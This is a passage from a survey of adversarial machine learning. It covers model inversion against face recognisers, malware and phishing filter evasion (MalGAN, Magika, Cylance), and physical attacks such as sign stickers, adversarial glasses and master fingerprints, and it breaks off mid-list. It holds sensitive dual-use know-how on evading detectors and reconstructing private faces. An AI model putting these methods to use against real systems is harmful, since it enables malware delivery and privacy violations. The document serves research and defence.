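Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by letting the attacker search only among images that a generator can draw. The attacker first trains a GAN on public photographs of other people. This teaches the generator what faces look like in general, but nothing about the person the attacker is after. The attacker then searches for the latent code

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \ -D(G(z)) \;-\; \lambda \log C_t(G(z))$$

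Here $D$ is the GAN's discriminator, which gives realistic images a higher score, and $C_t$ is the target model's probability for person $t$. The first term keeps the face realistic, and the second favors faces that the target model classifies as person $t$. With $\lambda = 100$, as in the experiments, raising that probability from 1% to 90% lowers the total by about 450.

Song and colleagues' evasion attack also searches latent codes, but for images that people and the target model label differently. An inversion succeeds only if the target model correctly identifies the person in the image.

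The attack needs white-box access. In the main test, the target networks had learned to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the GAN had trained on photographs of other people in that set. A separate classifier recognised the intended person in 28% to 46% of reconstructions, depending on the network, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

An attacker who already has part of a photograph does better. When Zhang and colleagues covered the centre of each face, the attack succeeded in 78% to 82% of cases. A GAN that filled the gap using only public data succeeded in 34%. Much of the recovered likeness therefore came from the target model.

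Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, removed the need to train a generator for the attack. They used StyleGAN2, a face generator that anyone can download, and dropped the discriminator term because it pulled the results towards the generator's own training data. They also made three other changes:

- **A different loss.** The usual cross-entropy loss has a gradient of size $1-p$ with respect to the person's raw score, where $p$ is the target's probability for that person. This falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the search stalls while the face still has many features of its random starting point. A loss based on the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry, keeps the gradient larger.
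- **Random crops.** The search changes the crop at every step, so the face has to satisfy the target in many versions.
- **A final selection.** The attacker makes 200 faces per person, tests each under 100 random crops, and keeps the 50 with the highest average probability. This assumes that a misleading image loses its score more easily than a true likeness.

The table gives the range of success rates over three target architectures, again according to a separate classifier.

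| Target's training data | Generator's training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, photographs of actors | FFHQ, photographs from Flickr | 92.73% to 95.33% |
| FaceScrub | MetFaces, faces in works of art | 73.07% to 79.83% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 73.14% to 82.96% |
| CelebA | MetFaces | 30.90% to 39.61% |
| Stanford Dogs, sorted by breed | AFHQ, portraits of dogs | 91.90% to 94.98% |

In a comparison on FaceScrub, the new attack succeeded in 88.46% of cases and Zhang and colleagues' attack in 13.11%. Making 200 faces took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The attack still requires access to the target's gradients. Struppek and colleagues consider this realistic because models get leaked and cloud providers can read the models they host.

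### Drawing out another participant's class

In collaborative learning, each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes in its parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed how a dishonest participant can draw out a class that only another participant, the victim, has data for:

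1. The attacker downloads the shared model, which has already begun to recognise the victim's class.
2. The attacker trains a generator to make images that the shared model assigns to that class. The shared model takes the place of the GAN's discriminator, so the generator never needs the victim's images.
3. The attacker labels these images as a different, invented class, trains a local copy of the model on them, and uploads the changes.
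4. The victim's next round of training has to separate the real images from the fakes, which makes the shared model more precise about the victim's class. The attacker downloads the new version and improves the generator.

The fourth step gives the attack much of its power. *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) explains that the victim updates the model to stop it placing real examples in the fake class. The attack works only while training continues. Hitaj and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits and on the 40 faces Fredrikson's group had used, and showed one generated face that closely resembles the victim's photograph.

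In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues object that these images show a typical member of a class and do not reproduce anyone's record. A generated 9 looks like the victim's 9s because all 9s look alike. When they ran the attack on a model that classified people by gender, it produced a generic female face, which did not reveal whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training data. They knew of no evidence that the method can distinguish a training image from another image of the same class, and *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the point. Melis and colleagues also knew of no real system in which one participant holds all the data for a class, as the attack assumes.

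Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their images are prototypes, but argue that a prototype can reveal a secret. If a class is labelled only with a meaningless code and the generator produces pictures of horses, the attacker learns that the victim has been collecting pictures of horses. How much a prototype reveals about individuals depends on what the classes are. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a good prototype is a picture of that person, but in a medical model whose classes are diseases, it would show a patient who doesn't exist.

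Melis and colleagues propose a stricter test for a privacy violation, under which the attacker must learn more about the training examples than about other members of the same class. Their attack meets this test without a generator, by analysing the updates that participants exchange. It identified whether a specific person's location history was in the training data with 99% precision.

### Whether the face resembles the person

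People judged Fredrikson's reconstructions, but most later papers follow Zhang and colleagues in using a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target. A reconstruction counts as a success if this classifier identifies the right person. Zhang's group chose a different network from the target because a reconstruction might exploit the target's quirks. This precaution works only if those quirks don't transfer to the second classifier, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

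*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly on Plug & Play reconstructions that did not resemble the intended person. The second classifier still named that person in 89.04% of cases. When given ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the dataset, it chose the paired name in only 0.94% of cases. The failed reconstructions therefore behave like unrestricted adversarial examples that transfer from the target to the second classifier.

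As a replacement judge, Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google that can compare images. It saw each reconstruction beside four real photographs and had to say whether they showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, it said yes to 93.84% of true matches and 4.41% of false ones. The researchers rescored 27 combinations of attack, target and data, including these:

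| Attack and target network | Target's data | Generator's data | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% |
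| Plug & Play, ResNeSt-101 | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ | 81.98% | 74.58% |

No combination reached 80% when Gemini judged the images. The rates fell most when the generator had trained on a different collection of faces, which is also the more realistic case. In the first row, the second classifier accepted about 95% of the images that Gemini accepted and about 90% of those that Gemini rejected, so it hardly distinguished the two groups. The 1.56% for faces from artworks is below Gemini's rate of false matches on real photographs, so it is not evidence that the attack worked.

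Gemini's error rates on real photographs are too low to explain the gap. If it erred at the same rates on generated faces, the 28.37% would correspond to a true rate of about 27%. It might make more mistakes on generated faces, although Ho and colleagues report that its judgments agree well with people's. Even the lower figures indicate a serious leak, since more than a quarter of the faces in that row still passed as the right person.

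### Defences and stronger attacks

The simplest defence is for the model to return less detailed outputs. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities greatly weakened their attack, but they hadn't tried to adapt the attack to rounding. Rounding also does nothing against someone who has the model itself.

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any single record. Zhang and colleagues found that it barely hindered their attack on a digit classifier, even at a strict setting. Differential privacy hides whether one image was in the training set, while inversion recovers what all the images of a class have in common. Hitaj and colleagues reached the same conclusion about collaborative learning. Protecting everything that one participant contributes would address their attack, but when Melis and colleagues tried this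 with a small number of participants, the shared model failed to learn. Zhang and colleagues also had trouble producing a useful face-recognition model with differential privacy.

Other defences change how the target learns. MID, for example, penalises the information that the model's output carries about its input, and TL-DMI uses transfer learning. Researchers have usually tested such defences with fixed attack settings, even if the defence disrupts the gradients that those settings depend on. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the Plug & Play attack slightly. They replaced its loss (in one version with the cross-entropy that Struppek and colleagues had abandoned) and made the search steps ten times larger.

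The table gives results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. The last column shows the highest success rate among the standard attack and the two modified versions.

| Defence | Accuracy on real faces | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
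| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Attack success rose most against NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. NegLS is a privacy defence that suppresses the attack's gradients, which makes it another case of gradient masking.

TL-DMI gave the best protection in the table and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. On CelebA, MID lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.2%, although it seems not to lower accuracy here. The strongest attack on CelebA also succeeded more often against the model with MID (78.1%) than against the undefended model (69.5%). RoLSS-SSF limited the attack's success rate to 4.5% on CelebA, but the model's accuracy was only 42.8%.

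These rates come from a second classifier, so they may include many of the false likenesses that Ho and colleagues found. Some of the increase is probably real, because the stronger attacks' reconstructions were also closer to the real photographs when measured with FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. The choice of classifier can also lower a score. For one adversarially trained target, the usual second classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one recognised 90.1% of the same images.

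Smith and colleagues also argue that models which resist perturbations leak more about their training data. A robust model relies on features that people can see, which a face generator can draw. Using a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to three defences, they predicted leakage from a model's accuracy with and without an adversarial attack. When they used the stronger attacks and the robust second classifier, the formula's fit on the wider set of models improved from 0.317 to 0.740, where 1 is perfect. If the pattern holds, adversarial training protects a face-recognition model against small perturbations but makes the faces of people in its training data easier to reconstruct. However, the evidence is a correlation, and a robust second classifier may favour reconstructions from robust targets because both rely on similar features.

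## What do the attacks threaten in malware, phishing and spam filters?

A malware detector is a classifier that labels a program malicious or benign, usually before anyone runs it. Spam and phishing filters do the same for messages and web pages. An attacker wants the classifier to label something harmful as harmless, and criminals have a financial reason to try.

Malware authors don't have to keep their changes small. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain that limiting the size of changes (a perturbation budget) makes sense for images because people decide what a picture shows and often look at the same picture as the classifier. Neither reason applies to malware. A file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, so a file with 1,000 altered bytes that still does harm is still malware. Nasr and colleagues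 count altered bytes anyway, because the number indicates how difficult an attack is and helps them compare defences.

The attacker's main constraint is that the program must still work. Changing one byte of a program can make it crash, whereas changing a pixel's colour always leaves a valid picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* adds that many features of a program can't be changed by a small amount. For example, an attacker could replace a call to the system function that writes to a file with one that reads from a file or one that writes to the system registry, and neither is obviously the smaller change.

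Phishing is a partial exception, because a page that gets past the filter must then convince a person. It has to look like the website of the bank or shop it imitates, but it need not closely match any particular stored page.

### How MalGAN disguises a program

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, attack malware detectors with a trained generator. Their system, MalGAN, represents each program by 160 yes/no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. They assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can obtain the detector's label for any program, but doesn't know what kind of model the detector is.

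The generator receives a program's feature list $m$ and ten random numbers. It returns a list $o$ of 160 values between 0 and 1, which the attacker rounds to a yes/no list $o'$. The altered program has every feature that appears in either list:

$$m' = m \ \text{OR} \ o'$$

The generator can add features but not remove them, because removing a function the malware needs could break it. The random numbers let the generator produce several disguises for the same program.

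Suppose a program's list of five features is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the generator returns (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7). Rounding gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), so the altered list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). The generator's low values for the first and third features have no effect, because the program already has those features.

Rounding also blocks the gradient, because moving 0.9 to 0.89 doesn't change the rounded value. Hu and Tan therefore train with the larger of each pair of values, $\max(m, o)$, which is (1, 0.9, 1, 0.3, 0.7) in the example. The gradient reaches the generator only through the three features that the program lacks.

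That gradient comes from a substitute model $C$, which learns from the real detector's answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator adds features to a batch of malware.
2. The attacker submits the altered malware and a batch of benign programs to the real detector and records its labels.
3. The attacker adjusts the substitute to reproduce those labels, whether or not they are correct.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator to lower the substitute's estimate that the altered malware is malicious.

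In symbols, the fourth step lowers

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,z}\big[\log C(\max(m, o))\big]$$

where $z$ is the list of random numbers. If the substitute's estimate for one program falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its contribution falls from about −0.1 to −2.3.

Despite its name, MalGAN has no discriminator that compares its output with real programs. Its loss also has no penalty for adding features, so the generator has no perturbation budget and can add any number of them. The generator is trained, starts from a real input, and learns about the target detector through a substitute model.

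### Detection rates before and after the attack

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and tested six types of detector. They trained MalGAN and the detector on the same programs in one set of tests and on different programs in the other, which is harder for the attacker. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught in programs held back for testing.

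| Detector | Same training set, before | Same training set, after | Different training sets, before | Different training sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
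| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote of the five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

The tree-based detectors caught slightly more than the others. Hu and Tan attribute this to trees being less like the neural network used as the substitute.

For comparison, Hu and Tan adapted an earlier gradient attack by Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time. When they ran it on a fixed substitute, the random forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's advantage to its generator's ability to make complex changes. The substitute's training data probably matter too, because the fixed substitute had learned only from unaltered programs, while MalGAN's learns from the generator's latest output, as the updated copy did in AdvGAN's black-box version. Retraining the substitute on altered programs helped the gradient attack mainly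 on the programs used for retraining, where detection fell to 46.18%, while detection on test programs was still 90.12%.

Hu and Tan don't report how many times MalGAN queried the detector, but their set-up implies roughly 1.3 million queries. When MalGAN and the detector shared a training set, it held about 108,000 programs, of which about 32,400 were malware. Each pass through the data required a new label for every altered malware sample, and the random forest's detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes. Each query in the experiment was only a list of 160 numbers, whereas someone attacking a real product would have to submit actual files.

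Retraining the detector helped only briefly. After Hu and Tan added MalGAN's examples to the random forest's training data, the forest caught all of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and the detection rate fell back to zero within one pass through the data. The same thing happened in each of ten rounds. MalGAN's advantage depends on malware authors being able to get a copy of every updated detector. Dunn's group saw a similar contest between an image classifier and a generator.

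Hu and Tan also report only how much malware the detectors caught, not how often they raised false alarms, so a detector that blocked every program would also score 100%. A defender could also exploit their generator's reliance on adding features. If a detector never treats an extra feature as evidence that a program is benign, adding features can't lower the program's malware score. Such a detector would probably be less accurate on ordinary files, because it would have to ignore every feature that suggests a program is harmless.

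### A changed list is not a working program

The main objection to MalGAN is that it outputs a list of features. Hu and Tan measured detection on these lists and did not build the corresponding programs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. Getting from features to a real object is easy for images, since an attacker can usually write any chosen pixel values to a file, but there is generally no formula that turns a list of features back into a program.

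Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that an attack on real objects must meet:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker needs a way to make the change in the object itself.
- **Preserved semantics.** The program must behave as before, which the attacker has to check with tests because no general method can prove it.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look genuine to an analyst who inspects it.
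- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive simple clean-up that doesn't involve machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker didn't intend to change. If $q$ is a program, $T$ the transformation and $\varphi$ the function that extracts features, then

$$\varphi(T(q)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $x$ is the original list, $\delta$ is the planned change and $\eta$ contains the side effects.

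Suppose a linear detector flags any program with a score above zero, and a piece of malware scores +2. Adding only one feature, with a weight of −3, would lower the score to −1 and let the program pass. But if the code that adds this feature also adds two others, with weights of +0.5 and +0.7, the real file scores +0.2 and the detector still flags it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if a suitable attack on its feature list exists. A suitable feature-list attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can alter any feature by any amount, which is often possible with images but rarely with software. MalGAN's near-zero detection rates therefore show that altered feature lists can evade detection, but not that an attacker can build programs with those features.

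They also show that the obstacle can be overcome. Their own attack copies working pieces of code from benign Android apps into malicious ones and removes nothing, so the malicious functions stay intact. On a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights across more features. Altering an app took a few minutes on average. However, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, which is a much stronger assumption than Hu and Tan's.

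### Tests on real files and commercial products

Some later work improved MalGAN's training. Mal-LSGAN, for example, uses a least-squares loss, but changing the loss doesn't solve the problem of turning a list of features into a program.

Other methods change the files themselves. GAMMA, by Demetrio and colleagues, adds material from benign programs to a malicious one. It chooses what to add with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants, keeps those with the best scores, and recombines and mutates them. GAMMA needs only the detector's outputs and uses no trained generator. Its search method is closer to that of the query-based perturbation attacks on images than to MalGAN's.

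White-box attacks can also use gradients to alter real files, even though bytes, unlike pixel values, can't change gradually. *Phantomware* (2026) describes attacks that convert each byte into a list of numbers, compute the gradient there, and then choose the nearest list that corresponds to a valid byte. It applies these attacks and GAMMA to five real samples from each of 57 malware families, and uses the altered files as extra training data to help detectors recognise new campaigns. Linux malware has received less attention, but *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) presents a generator for Linux programs that must also keep them working.

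*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) compares several tools for producing such files. A version of GAMMA consistently evaded the research classifiers, though it tended to make the files larger. The researchers then submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a service that at the time ran 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten products they ranked highest resisted the attacks well, but certain products outside the ten missed many altered files from most of the tools. Evading a research classifier is therefore a poor guide to evading a leading product, probably in part because commercial products combine machine learning with other checks.

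A classifier can also be the weak point of a larger system. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's file type, then sends the attachment to a scanner that specialises in that type. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, attacked Magika rather than the scanners. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, Gmail sends it to the wrong scanner, which may not recognise the malware.

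The researchers chose which bytes to alter by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models. Changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases. Google had published Magika's code and parameters and was using the same parameters in Gmail, so this was a white-box attack on a deployed system. Most of the measurements concern Magika alone, but the researchers also showed that some files could pass the whole pipeline, which they tested with Gmail's permission. They then helped Google deploy a stronger version that relies partly on keeping some details secret. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against this version 20% of the time.

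This is a small perturbation attack, although the attackers did not need to keep it small. It is also evidence that gradients can be useful outside laboratories, since the researchers argue that misleading Magika was easier than disguising malware from the specialised scanners.

### The Proofpoint and Cylance cases

Two public security records describe attacks on commercial filters from 2019. In both cases the attacker could manage without a generator.

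Proofpoint's e-mail filter for companies wrote its scores into message headers, according to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Someone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write e-mails that would score better. This is model extraction followed by evasion, as in the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, except that the filter supplied scores as well as labels. The entry doesn't specify whether the e-mails would be altered versions of old ones or new messages, so the case fits neither "discriminative" nor "generative" well.

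INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Wendt's *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern* nevertheless cites the flaw as one of a few signs that such attacks were already happening. The record describes the flaw but mentions no criminal use of it.

Cylance's antivirus product relied on a neural network. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that appending certain strings of text to a malicious file usually made the product accept it. The strings came from a video game that, SecurityWeek reported, the product seemed to treat specially. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight said the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

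CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported bypass rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. It notes that an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate. Three days after the announcement, Cylance issued a patch that added checks for tampering, limited the weight of single features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. SecurityWeek wrote that the company played down the impact.

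The Cylance bypass is a perturbation attack that resembles a universal perturbation, because one set of strings worked on most files. Like MalGAN, it only added material. Skylight found the strings by studying how the product extracted and weighed features. The patch shows why Pierazzi and colleagues warn attackers against relying on brittle features, which a vendor can remove. The CERT Coordination Center still expected the remaining features to leave enough room for tampering, and thought Skylight's analysis method would probably work on other products. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

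### What phishers do in practice

The published accounts of both cases describe weaknesses and demonstrations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do and concluded that they mostly use simple tactics. The researchers found no real incident involving gradient-based adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database.

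Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. In a small group of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. They saw no sign that attackers had used gradients, though they concede that this doesn't rule it out.

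That caution is necessary because the sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach the experts. The altered bytes or pixels also don't reveal how an attacker chose them.

Real filters also give attackers less information than many researchers assume in their experiments. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the upper ones are designed to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Its response combines several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it or whether a model was involved. An attacker using a method such as MalGAN would have trouble collecting a million labels from a system like this. Proofpoint's headers, unusually, gave outsiders a clear score for each message.

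Apruzzese and colleagues argue that counting queries also doesn't account for the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

A page that evades the filter may still fail to deceive its human target. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. The detector compares each page's appearance with the websites of known brands, and treats a page as harmless if it resembles none of them. A successful page must therefore look like the brand to a person but not to the model. In this respect it resembles an unrestricted adversarial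 example, even if the phisher made it by hand. Most of the pages supplied by the company behind the detector were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of those in the study as phishing. Other pages deceived most participants, including people who worked in IT.

Newer studies still point mainly to methods other than gradients. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues examined messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had evaded every filter. They had to build an analysis system to overcome cloaking, which shows security scanners something different from what the victim sees, so the classifier never receives the harmful page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites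 Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim about real attackers and offers no new evidence for it.

Synthesis from scratch may matter most in e-mail. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that an automated spear-phishing attack, which aims its messages at particular people, got past nearly all the commercial and academic detectors in its tests. This was also a researchers' experiment, run to support a new detector. That detector looks for claims about the sender's identity that it can disprove, such as a false claim to come from a well-known organisation. Rewording the message doesn't make such a claim true, so the attacker would have to give up the impersonation or make it harder to check.

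## What do the attacks threaten in face recognition and other camera systems?

Someone standing in front of a camera controls only the scene, which the camera turns into pixel values, whereas a malware author controls every byte of the file that a detector examines. An attacker can reach the camera system's model in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker changes the scene, for example by putting stickers on a sign, wearing patterned glasses or holding up a photograph. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the software an image or video file as if the camera had captured it.

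Injection gives the attacker the control over exact pixel values that most perturbation attacks assume. It also suits synthesised faces, which are already image files. A presentation attack needs a bolder pattern because viewing conditions alter what the camera records. If a faint perturbation lightens one pixel by 0.1 and darkens its neighbour by 0.1, a camera at twice the distance averages the two into a single pixel and the changes cancel. A new angle stretches the pattern, and different light changes its colours.

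Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe two more obstacles. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and an attacker can alter a road sign but not the background behind it, which digital attacks usually perturb too.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt's group dealt with these obstacles by searching for one set of stickers that works across many photographs of the same sign:

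$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J(\theta,\ x_i + T_i(M\delta),\ t)\big]$$

The last term is the target's loss for the wrong label $t$, averaged over photographs $x_i$ taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and over digitally cropped or brightened versions of them. The function $T_i$ rotates and resizes the stickers to fit each photograph. The mask $M$ confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, then placed the mask where those changes appeared.

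NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies its distances to all the printable colours. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.1 and 0.9, a sticker with a grey level of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and one at 0.9 would score zero.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones, with 95.7% accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the speed-limit label the researchers had chosen.

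| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the US classifier gave the stickered sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. But a car would probably take a vote over several frames, and with more than 80% of frames wrong, the vote would be wrong too.

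These were white-box attacks on classifiers, and the researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had during the search. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the US classifier gave the chosen label in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which could be just as dangerous on a road.

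A car also has to find the sign in the scene first, using an object detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reported that altered road signs did not yet endanger detectors, which self-driving cars use more often than plain classifiers, but that other attacks do work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues say they later extended their method to a detector called YOLO. The sticker results show that a printed perturbation can still work when the viewpoint changes, but they are weak evidence about any car on the road in 2026, because its software combines several models and sensors.

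### Glasses designed by a generator

In 2016, Sharif's group used a gradient search to colour a pair of spectacle frames so that a face recognition system would misidentify the wearer. The frames worked, but people could often tell that they were odd. It is hard to write a formula for what makes glasses look ordinary, so Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a generator to learn it from examples.

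They collected 8,340 pictures of real glasses from the web and transferred the colours and textures to frames of one fixed shape. The generator turns 25 random numbers into a pattern for those frames. A discriminator judges whether the pattern looks real, and the target recogniser judges a photograph of the attacker with the frames added. The generator then learns from a weighted average of two gradients:

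$$d = \kappa\, d_1 + (1-\kappa)\, d_2$$

Here $d_1$ is the direction that makes the frames look more real, and $d_2$ is the direction that makes the recogniser more wrong. The researchers scaled the two gradients to the same length and set $\kappa$ to 0.25, which weights fooling the recogniser three times as heavily as realism. They also stopped training early, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

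The design resembles AdvGAN, but it alters only the pixels covered by the frames and is allowed to change them a lot. The size of the allowed change affects how often the attack succeeds. PGD, run on the same area with a limit of 0.12 per pixel, made the recogniser name a chosen person in only 3% to 13% of digital tests, compared with 88% to 100% for the generator. The researchers' 2016 search, run without a tight limit, did about as well as the generator in these tests. The generator did better only when they printed the frames.

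For the physical tests, three of the researchers wore 3D-printed frames with the patterns glued on. They attacked four recognisers, two trained on 10 people and two on 143. A camera filmed them from a fixed distance as they moved their heads in a room without outside windows. To prepare, they had trained each generator on 45 photographs of the wearer in different poses.

| Share of video frames | Generated glasses | 2016 glasses |
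|---|---|---|
| Recogniser did not identify the wearer | 97% | 67% |
| Recogniser named the chosen person | 68% | 31% |

The second row overstates the attack's success. If impersonating one randomly chosen person failed, the researchers tried another, up to four in all, and they left the failures out of the average. In the attempts they kept, the impersonation worked in 3% to 100% of frames. A thief who wants to open one particular account can't switch to an easier victim. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition has a much better chance.

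The attack withstood changes in lighting only because the researchers had modelled them. The wearers avoided recognition in 96% of frames when brightness ranged from that of a dim corridor to that of a well-lit shop. When the researchers left out the lighting model, one wearer's success rate fell from 88% to 40%. Against one of the two architectures, turning the head ten degrees to the side roughly halved the odds of success.

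Sharif and colleagues also asked 301 people to sort flat pictures of frames into real and computer-generated designs. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the generated designs used in the physical tests and 34% of the earlier generated designs.

An attacker can sometimes use glasses that weren't designed specifically for them. In digital tests, ten patterns from generators trained on 100 people let more than 90% of the remaining people avoid recognition. Patterns made for one recogniser architecture were less reliable on the other. When the researchers showed videos of successful physical attacks to the other type of recogniser, between 20% and 52% of the video frames fooled it.

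### One fingerprint for many people

The glasses are made for one wearer and one recogniser. In another kind of attack, the attacker searches for a single fingerprint or face that the system will accept as many different people, and so needs no information about the victim.

Phones are a natural target because their fingerprint sensors are small and capture only part of a finger. A phone therefore stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if any of them matches. The false-match rate is the probability that two prints from different people match, and the phone's maker sets it by choosing how similar two prints must be to count as a match. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a stranger's print compared with 12 stored partials has about a 1.2% chance of matching at least one, if the comparisons are independent.

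Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, raised that chance by searching the latent codes of a fingerprint generator:

1. Train a GAN on real fingerprints, so that it turns 100 numbers into a picture of a print.
2. Draw a batch of codes, generate the prints, and count how many people in a training set each one matches.
3. Shift the distribution from which the codes come towards the best ones, and repeat.

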